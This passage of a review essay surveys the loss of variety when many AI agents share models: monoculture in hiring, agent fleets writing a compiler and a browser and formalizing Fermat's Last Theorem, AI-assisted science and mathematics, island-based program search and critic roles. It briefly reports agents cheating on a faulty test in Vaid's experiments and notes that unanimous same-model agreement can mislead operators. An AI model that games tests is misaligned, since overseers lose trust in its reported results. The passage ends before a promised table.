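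Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and used a language model to label the comparison in each answer. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. Among answers with a single metaphor, the effective number of different comparisons was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, so these results are close to a worst case. People have likened time to a river since antiquity, and there is no good sample of human answers to compare with the models' answers.

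When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers using the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. Such instructions can therefore make agents less likely to start with the same idea, but there is little sign that they add many new ones.

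### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

Similar judgments can also harm decision-makers who each have to choose something different. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that would give both firms the same ranking.

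For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm, a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

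| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both adopt it, each averages 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would average with its own ranking. When the firms share a ranking, a candidate whom the algorithm underrates is underrated by both. Both firms pass over the best candidate 12.7 percent of the time when they share the algorithm, and 11.6 percent when they don't.

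Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some algorithm will produce this result whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm choosing second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. The result also requires that the algorithm be only slightly more accurate than the firms' own rankings. In the example, both firms would gain by sharing the algorithm if its factor were 0.44.

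The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model of ranking errors. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a lottery weighted by the remaining candidates' values, sharing a ranking has no effect on average. The losses can also be small. In one example with three firms and four candidates, each firm averaged 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss was about 4 percent.

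Later work suggests that the damage is more limited still. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not pose a grave risk there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms use the algorithm's output strategically instead of following its recommendation. Agents that share a list of promising ideas could do something similar if each took into account that the others were reading the same list.

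### People whom every system rejects

Several employers may each do well on average while all rejecting the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people who fail with every system by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, all three will reject 12.5 percent of applicants. If all three actually reject 25 percent, the ratio is 2.

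Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components have higher ratios. They trained models for different tasks on German credit records and US census data, using either the same people's records or separate samples. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but barely changed accuracy, so the effect would not have been visible from accuracy alone. The ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups.

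Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. In tests with photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a common foundation. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the foundation's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. The adapted models shared more failures when developers kept the foundation fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model.

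Kim and colleagues simulated the hiring case with language models that rated real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using various models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were necessarily unfair.

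The number of interviews doesn't determine how many people get jobs. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or many, because a firm whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list. Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out, but they find no general reason to expect it to exclude a particular social group more often.

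Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm filled one job. The firms hired the least suitable people when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They hired the most suitable people when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy mattered more than the lost variety.

### When one system can explore enough

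A fixed number of jobs also means that firms have to try people lower on the list. Ideas are different, because a hundred agents can all pick the same one. To model choices of this kind, Hedden and Raghavan had 1,000 simulated users choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the one with the better record so far. Users who all shared one record were more likely to end without enough evidence to identify the better option than users split into groups that kept their own records. They prove that this holds generally if the process runs long enough.

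They also discuss conditions under which a shared system explores enough, such as when it deliberately tries uncertain options or when some users ignore its advice. Another remedy is to combine many independent judgments into one system. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they all used the average of many independent estimates. Firms that used separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst.

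Such a combination is still a monoculture in that everyone uses one system, but its advantage comes from the independent estimates inside it. An operator can easily pool a fleet's judgments, whereas competing firms may have no practical way to pool theirs. But pooling adds little if the fleet consists of copies of one model, as the effective-number formula shows.

### When agents compete for scarce resources

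Using different models doesn't always make a group of agents safer. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points, without knowing its capacity. Each agent used a very small language model to forecast demand from recent rounds, and had a tendency to follow or oppose the forecast. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise.

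When the resource had fewer than four places, agents that used different models and learned from their scores overloaded it more often than identical agents that chose at random. With four or more places, the diverse learners did best, and with five or six they almost never overloaded it. The change came when capacity was about half the number of agents.

In a version where agents could also form groups, the seven agents typically split into two opposing blocs of three, with one left over. Three agents that act together overload a resource with one or two places, but fit easily into one with four or more. With a single place, the agents in this version overloaded the resource 91.5 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 26 percent that would be expected if each used it independently with probability 1/7.

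Johnson calculated the result for the identical agents in that comparison instead of running them, and assumed that they acted at random with a probability that matched the capacity, which the other agents didn't know. The comparison is therefore not really between diverse and identical language models. Among agents that learned, diversity helped even when places were scarce, and identical agents did worst because they could all move together. The random agents were also identical, but they did well because they acted independently. Agents that share a crowded job queue could get a similar benefit if each waited a random time before trying again.

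The experiment shows that using different models isn't enough if their actions become correlated through learning. It is uncertain how well the numbers apply to larger groups of current models, since these agents only forecast strings of digits and a separate program turned the forecasts into actions.

### Warnings about monoculture, and the case for a uniform model

*Scaling Sameness* (2026), by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same or similar models all fail in the same way. To the operator, this looks like confirmation, because several agents have checked the work and agreed. Gradient Institute advises operators to consider which models their agents are built on and to treat unanimous agreement on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. It also recommends checks that work differently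 from a language model, such as human review or fixed rules.

The article is an argument about risk and doesn't document failures. Its main numerical evidence is the 60 percent figure from Kim and colleagues, which supports the claim that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The figure doesn't measure how often whole systems of agents fail together.

One argument for uniformity is that it can make a system easier to inspect and correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes every decision, because with many algorithms the outcome depends on how they interact. Similarly, if all the agents in a group run one model, the operator has one set of weaknesses to test for, and a correction can reach every agent. With five models and the same testing budget, each model gets a fifth of the tests.

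This argument is strongest for faults that someone can anticipate. Every copy shares any fault that the tests miss, and the other copies are unlikely to notice it. An operator can keep much of the benefit of a uniform model by checking its results in other ways, such as running the code or redoing a calculation with ordinary software. Those checks can also be wrong, but they are less likely to go wrong in the same places as the model.

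## What has been observed in working agent systems and in science

Several companies have published accounts of running large groups of agents on real projects. These accounts can show that a failure happens in practice, but not how often, because companies choose which runs to write about. They rarely show why it happens, because engineers trying to finish a project tend to change several things at once. Studies of science as a whole have a similar weakness, since scientists aren't randomly assigned to use AI.

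### Fleets that write code and proofs

Three accounts are detailed enough to compare. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) reports on experiments at the company behind the programming tool Cursor, where agents built a web browser, among other things. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, writing out its proof so that a computer can check every step.

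| | C compiler | Cursor's projects | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | 20 or more at first, later hundreds | Dozens in September, 1,000 in November |
| Failure | All agents fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's work | Agents waited for access to a shared file, then avoided hard tasks | In early attempts, agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating |
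| Remedy | A test that gave each agent different files | Separate planners, workers and a judge | A shared graph of unproved statements; in November, a lead agent and a database |

The compiler team was made up of copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked for two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The team had no leader. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Each agent mostly took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one.

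The agents ran into trouble when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was in effect a single task, so all 16 hit the same bug, and having 16 agents didn't help. Carlini's solution was a new test that randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC, an established compiler, and compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in the files left to the agents' compiler, and an agent could keep shrinking that set until it found the bug.

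Suppose 20 of the kernel's files trigger bugs, and each agent gets a random 5 percent of all files. An agent has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one of the 20, but only about a 5 percent chance of getting one that another given agent also has. The method misses faults that appear only when two files are compiled together with the new compiler, so the team needed another technique to find those pairs.

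The agents duplicated one another's work because they were copies of one model looking at the same error. This wasn't premature convergence in the sense of settling on a worse option, since the bug did need fixing. Carlini solved the duplication by giving the agents different problems, much as the simulations of search start each searcher at a different random point. The agents could still see all of one another's code.

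The finished compiler had a conventional design. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who found it closer to a "competent textbook implementation" than to an experimental one. The agents may have considered few designs, but they also had little reason to try anything unusual, because Carlini had specified parts of the design himself and the tests rewarded compatibility with existing software. Carlini reports no comparison run with a single agent on the same budget, or with separate teams starting from different designs.

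### Agents that avoided hard tasks

The failure at Cursor comes closer to premature convergence. At first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Agents held the file for too long or failed to release it, so 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Lin's team then let all agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult problems. Work went on for long periods without progress.

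These agents exploited rather than explored. Like March's slow learners, an agent that takes on a hard task may help the group but do worse itself, going a long time without results. But Lin doesn't establish that this is why the agents didn't explore. Their instructions could also have made them cautious, since Lin reports that prompt wording affected the system more than the choice of model or the surrounding software did.

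The team then gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for the browser in close to a week.

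The account is good evidence that a flat group can get stuck on easy work, but weaker evidence that hierarchy fixed the problem. The new system also had fresh starts, which Lin says are still necessary from time to time to combat "tunnel vision", and it came to use different models for different roles. A test of hierarchy alone would give a flat group the same models and fresh starts. It would also help to know how good the planners' choices were, because in Koçak and colleagues' simulation, hierarchies agreed fastest but were the most likely to get stuck on a second-best option.

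More structure didn't always help. Lin's team added an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers, then removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version with thousands of agents, in which a root planner delegates to planners below it. Carlini's 16 agents worked without a planner, perhaps because the tests had already split the work into separate tasks. A group of agents may therefore need a planner mainly when nothing else divides the work among them.

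### A thousand agents on one proof

Dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, took 11 days to produce Anthropic's first complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on.

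In November, Martin and colleagues repeated the task without the platform or the researcher. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first run. Their proof was a seventh as long as the original, which had 13 million lines.

The shorter proof shows that the September team's proof was far longer than necessary. But that team was aiming for a correct proof of any length, so this isn't a case of premature convergence. The November agents also used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September team had proved, so the comparison can't show what the larger team or the database contributed.

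The 1,000 agents also didn't have to search widely for a strategy, because their instructions included a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 59 intermediate statements to prove. The run is strong evidence that a very large fleet can coordinate, but it doesn't show whether such a fleet would try enough different routes if nobody supplied one. Some of the failures had nothing to do with the agents' decisions. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

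Anthropic and Cursor wrote the instructions for all their own agents, but on an open network many different people write them. On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, the people who run the agents can tell them what to write. If many agents there adopt the same phrase or belief, the cause may be copying, a shared model, or similar instructions. Counting similar posts can't separate these causes. To do that, a researcher would have to know each agent's model and instructions, and compare agents that read the network with otherwise identical agents that don't.

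### Narrower topics in research that uses AI

Science is a much larger group of searchers, most of them people. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, a 2026 *Nature* article by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. Compared with expert judgments, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI-using papers that the model found.

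The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent. Most used older methods, such as support vector machines (a way of sorting data into classes) and neural networks for images. Language models appear only in the last few years of the data, so the study is mainly about scientists using statistical tools and only slightly about scientists using chatbots or agents.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI came to lead a research project after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 for the others. These differences may partly arise because prolific scientists have more chances to write a paper that uses AI. But Hao and colleagues found that the advantages in output and citations remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this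 less likely to be the whole explanation.

To measure how much ground the papers covered, Hao and colleagues gave each one an embedding of 768 numbers. For a batch of n papers with embeddings p₁ to pₙ, they calculated the average c and then the distance from it to the farthest paper:

$$KE = \max_{1 \le i \le n} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

This "knowledge extent" was typically 4.63 percent smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. One unusual paper can determine a batch's extent, so how the papers are distributed also matters. AI papers were more concentrated on particular topics within the space they covered.

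Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many researchers working around a few popular results without building on each other's work, which can lead to overlap. But the papers that cited a given AI paper covered 3.46 percent more ground than those that cited a non-AI one. Individual AI papers therefore don't seem to lead to narrower follow-up work, and the narrowing comes instead from AI papers clustering in the same areas.

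### What else could explain the narrowing

The 4.63 percent is a difference between AI papers and non-AI papers, so science as a whole did not necessarily narrow by that amount. If AI papers are published in addition to the others, every topic the others cover is still covered. Science narrows only if AI draws researchers away from other topics, and comparing the two sets of papers can't establish that. Because AI papers were 0.75 percent of the total, their effect on overall coverage was probably small for most of the period, though it could grow as more scientists use AI.

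Some of the difference may come from the method. Hao and colleagues used titles and abstracts both to find the AI papers and to place all papers in the embedding space. Abstracts that mention neural networks may end up closer together just because they share those words, even when one is about skin cancer and another about asteroids. Papers that share any other technique might look narrow too, so it would be useful to compare the AI papers with, for instance, papers that all use a particular kind of microscope.

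Hao and colleagues' results best support the availability of data as the explanation. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are often scarce, may therefore get less attention. The study is observational, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully identify a causal link.

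The same pull could affect a fleet of agents even if they don't copy each other, because an agent that has to raise a score will favour questions that come with data and a quick test.

### The record in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence against a general expectation that AI narrows search. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

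Experts had failed for decades to solve many of these problems, so a system that could only repeat the usual approaches probably wouldn't have solved them. One of the proofs OpenAI released in October concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says the problem had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. The AI's proof doesn't use such a formula, so it left the approach on which people had got stuck, as a search must do to escape a local optimum.

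Other proofs made progress by combining known ideas. The same release included a proof that rules out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in part of the region where they had been possible. Leech and colleagues report that the paper presenting this proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The AI results also used more than one kind of argument. By Leech and colleagues' count, counterexamples settled only 78 of the 372 problems in the release, about a fifth.

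A computer can check a mathematical proof, an advantage most fields lack. Lean, the language of the Fermat proof, rejects any step that doesn't follow, even if a thousand copies of a model agree that it does. Models that talk only to one another tend to narrow what they talk about, whereas a proof checker gives an agent new information after every attempt. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question, because the checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

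A checker also makes rare successes useful. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding and attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one proof, and nobody has to read the failures. This is March's competition in which only the best result counts. But the calculation doesn't apply if all the attempts follow the same hopeless idea. The checker can confirm that each step is valid without showing whether the approach can lead to a proof, so it catches mistakes more reliably than it prevents a narrow search.

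### What the proofs leave out

A proof records only the approach that worked, so judging how varied the search was also requires the failed attempts, which are mostly unavailable. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the October release covers results on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the problems without a result, outsiders can't tell whether the model tried many different ideas or kept repeating one.

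OpenAI says most of the results in its mathematics release came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Those results therefore aren't evidence about fleets of agents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues consider too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents.

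OpenAI used a swarm of that size a month earlier. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, also formalized in Lean, that the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the run took 88 hours. The result shows that a very large swarm can solve a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years, so early convergence, if it happened, did not prevent a solution. Finding out whether communication helped would take a second run with the same amount of computing and 10,000 agents that could not read one another's work.

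Counting solved problems is also a limited way to measure exploration. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate at which mathematicians and AI systems solve problems on existing lists a crude measure. Those lists contain only questions that people had already thought to ask. Hao and colleagues worry that AI leads scientists to solve known problems instead of posing new ones, and dozens of solved problems are consistent with that. Still, there are early signs that the solutions open up further work. Within four days of OpenAI's October release, four other papers in the release had cited its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and at least one follow-up had appeared elsewhere.

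## Tests of designs meant to preserve disagreement

A group of agents that keeps pursuing several ideas uses time and computing that it could have used on its best one. A fair test therefore compares the design with a simpler method given the same amount of time and computing. Many published tests instead remove one part of a large system and check whether the score falls. This can show that the part matters within that system, but not that the whole system performs better than a simpler method.

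### Islands of programs

In evolutionary program search, a language model writes new versions of a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the model reads some of the better ones before writing the next. If all the programs share one pool, the search may keep refining a program that scored well early. Many systems therefore divide the pool into islands, which develop separately and exchange programs only occasionally.

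Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) present in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, uses islands as follows:

1. The system creates several islands, each with a copy of the same simple starting program.
2. It picks an island at random and takes two programs from it, favouring short programs with high scores.
3. The language model reads both programs and writes a third. If the new program runs correctly, the system stores it on the same island with its score.
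4. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each one with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Within each island, the system also groups programs whose scores match on every test input. It picks a group before it picks a program, so a hundred near-copies can't crowd out one program with different strengths.

The separation is temporary. With ten islands, at most five lines of work survive the first restart. The islands also start from the same program and use the same language model, so the differences they preserve arise by chance, much as with subgroups in the simulations.

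FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before in that many dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points, on a grid with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. Only four of 140 runs found the 512-point set. At that rate, an operator needs about 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success, so islands within a run don't remove the need for separate runs.

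DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve kept the islands. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), both periodically copy top-scoring programs from one island to another. Later systems differ in what they share between islands. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) never lets an island's best program migrate, so that each island stays distinct. *Evo-B&B* (2026) mostly passes on design ideas instead of whole programs, and takes them from programs that behave differently from those on the receiving island. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), one long-running agent works on each island and decides whether to use its neighbours' best programs. It can also read every other island's programs at any time, so how separate the islands stay depends on the agents' choices.

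ShinkaEvolve also checks new programs for novelty. Before running a program, it compares the program's embedding with those of programs already on the island. If the closest match has a cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. In Lange and colleagues' tests, rejecting near-copies helped considerably, but adding the language model's judgment helped little.

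### What happens without the islands

Removing the islands usually lowers the score. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) searches for useful ways to transform data. Of all the changes it tested, merging the islands into one pool caused the largest drop, because the search narrowed towards a few dominant kinds of transformation. In *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026), the average score was 0.729 without islands and 0.712 when the system kept its islands but always built on the top scorers. How a system chooses which program to improve may therefore matter at least as much as whether it has islands.

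*Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied the probability that the language model combined programs from different islands. Results improved steadily as this probability rose from zero, meaning complete isolation, to 50 percent, the highest value tested.

*AdaEvolve* (2026) opens a new island only when all the existing ones have stalled. In packing 26 circles into a square, it averaged 2.629, against 2.619 for two fixed islands and 2.589 for five. In filtering a noisy signal, it averaged 0.718, against 0.551 for two fixed islands and 0.609 for five. Five fixed islands therefore did worse than two on the packing problem but better on the filtering problem. If a run produces 100 programs, five islands get only about 20 each, which may be too few to develop an idea.

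These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of opening islands on demand. Each average comes from three runs. In the main results, the same system averaged 0.698 on the signal problem, with a best score of 0.718. In the run that *AdaEvolve* describes in detail, which reached about 0.718, the system never opened a new island, so this feature can't explain the score.

When progress stalls, the system also has a separate language model read the recent failures and propose another approach, such as a different kind of algorithm. Removing this step caused the largest loss on both problems, lowering the averages to 2.521 and 0.548. A stalled group may therefore gain more from a new idea than from better protection of its existing ones.

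### Islands against simpler methods

Islands compare less favourably when budgets are equal. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search procedures with four language models on three mathematical problems, generating more than 3.1 million programs. Their baseline was a very narrow search that always tried to improve the best program found so far.

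No procedure was reliably best across the 12 combinations of model and problem. Versions of OpenEvolve with islands and other additions generally ranked below simpler procedures that added only a little exploration. The simplest form of exploration, occasionally starting from a random earlier program, helped in some combinations and hurt in others.

The study is good evidence against using islands by default, but it doesn't cover long searches. Each run generated between 160 and 1,600 programs, whereas the FunSearch results took about a million. The full OpenEvolve procedure also combines islands with other ways of promoting diversity, so the islands may not be the reason for its weaker results.

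*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, which selects programs by score during its search, with two methods that don't. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random sample of earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for more. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the second method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results could be due to luck.

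On one of the nine problems, the formulation itself limited every method, and more diversity within the search could not have removed that limit. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521, where lower is better. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, so the earlier agreement did not mean that little improvement was possible.

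### The power to send work back

A team member with authority to reject work could reopen a question that the team had settled too early. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this by having two teams each write a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, using the same specifications and customer reviews. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, with the same models in the same roles. The manager could send work back up to twice in the hierarchical team, but could only comment in the flat team.

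Five language models judged the reports. The flat teams scored slightly higher than the hierarchical teams on usefulness, 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5, and also on clarity, though the clarity result depended more on which judges were included. The hierarchical teams used 51.5 percent more tokens.

The drafts help explain the difference. The hierarchical writer's first drafts were much like the flat teams' reports. When the manager sent work back in this experiment, the writer typically kept 88 percent of the old text and added qualifications instead of reconsidering the analysis. The final hierarchical reports contained 5.0 hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per thousand words, compared with 3.3 in the flat reports.

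A small check with two human readers was inconclusive. They preferred the flat report in 21 of the 39 comparisons where they had a preference, and they often disagreed with each other. The models may have penalized hedging more than people do, and some of the hedges may have been justified.

Agachan and colleagues recommend giving a manager this authority only when the manager can verify something. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. They could automatically check only whether reports stated the laptops' specifications correctly, and 85 of the 86 reports got every specification right, so the manager had almost no factual mistakes to catch. The members of their flat teams also worked in sequence, so the result provides little evidence about flat teams whose members all influence one another, as in Koçak and colleagues' simulation.

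### Appointed critics

Another design gives one agent the job of objecting. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models run a simulated company through nine periods between 1990 and 2040. In each period, three departments proposed strategies, a "Red Team" attacked them, and a board decided what the company should become. A judge scored each decision, comparing it with real history in the first six periods, and recorded lessons that the company had to consult later.

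Ghosh ran the simulation four times. In one run, the Red Team worked separately from the other roles and set numerical conditions for stopping each project, such as fewer than three of ten support managers confirming a problem. The board adopted the conditions every time. The company spent fifty simulated years on small manual trials and never built a product, yet it had the highest average score for the historical periods, 66.0 out of 100. The scoring rewarded caution and did not measure whether the company had entered the businesses that became valuable.

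The content of the company's memory may also have mattered. The three companies whose records described technology, markets or buyers changed their business at all eight opportunities. The company with the strict Red Team recorded only lessons about testing procedures, and it changed its business three times. Because the strict Red Team and the procedural records occurred in the same run, the experiment can't separate their effects.

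Ghosh also found that companies often knew of the right idea but didn't choose it. In all 24 historical periods across the four runs, the judge rated the company higher for recognizing coming changes than for choosing what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In the first run, for instance, the company generated varied ideas but lost the benefit of that variety when it chose among them. In 1996, one department proposed ranking web pages by users' clicks, but the board built an exchange for business documents instead and cancelled the research in 1998.

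The historical scores are hard to trust because the models already knew the history, a problem Ghosh calls leakage. Scores rose over the periods, but the judge also found more signs that decisions relied on later knowledge. Within runs, the correlation between a period's score and its freedom from hindsight was −0.58. The same model played the company and the judge, and the judge chose which facts to include in the next briefing. A 1990 briefing, for example, mentioned an early proposal for what became the Web. The proposal was public by then, but few people at the time would have singled it out. The models in the three later runs had probably also seen records from the first. The four runs are best read as examples of what can go wrong, since they don't measure how often it does.

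Research on people gives another reason to doubt appointed critics. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the majority. The sincere dissenter was better than any of the assigned ones at getting others to think of solutions. People may merely tolerate an objection they know was assigned, but think that a colleague who really disagrees might know something they don't.

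An operator can control whether an agent's objection rests on separate evidence, though it isn't clear what it would mean for a language model's objection to be sincere. An agent that has run a different experiment can report what it found, whereas a copy told to disagree has only the information the other agents have. In Vaid's experiments, honest agents reduced cheating by warning that a test was faulty, a fact that other agents could check.

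### Choosing whom to consult

Agents can also narrow their search by always consulting the same peer. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, language models tended to do this when they had to choose between two peers, a standard problem called a two-armed bandit. One peer answered arithmetic questions correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. If an agent tries each once, the worse peer looks better 20 percent of the time, so the agent has to keep testing both for a while.

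The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, does this by giving each peer a score:

$$\text{score} = \bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Here x̄ is the peer's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has chosen that peer, and t is the total number of choices. Suppose that after 20 choices, peer A has succeeded 10 times out of 16 and peer B once out of 4. A's score is 0.63 + 0.61 = 1.24, and B's is 0.25 + 1.22 = 1.47. The algorithm tries B again, because four attempts are too few to rule B out. B's bonus of 1.22 shrinks as the agent chooses B more often.

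In a version where one peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, Qwen2.5-7B on its own mostly used the worse peer in 50 percent of runs. That share fell to 23 percent when its instructions included the upper confidence bound (UCB) formula, and to zero when a separate program calculated the scores and the model only had to read them. This small model could follow a sound exploration rule but couldn't reliably do the calculations itself. Without such help, GPT-5 explored only somewhat more than Qwen2.5-7B.

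The proposed remedy, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), takes the choice of peer away from the language model. For each possible peer, it calculates

$$\hat{\theta}^{\top} x + \alpha \sqrt{x^{\top} A^{-1} x}$$

The vector x describes the peer's current situation, including its past success, how much its answer differs from the agent's own, and how unusual the answer is in the group. The first term predicts how useful the peer will be, using weights θ̂ that MACE learns from earlier rounds. The second term adds a bonus for situations with little past evidence. The matrix A records that evidence, and α controls the size of the bonus.

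In one test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received a different passage, and only two passages contained evidence needed for the answer. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers after five rounds, first while MACE was learning and then on new questions with its weights fixed. Before any discussion, the agents were right about 15 percent of the time.

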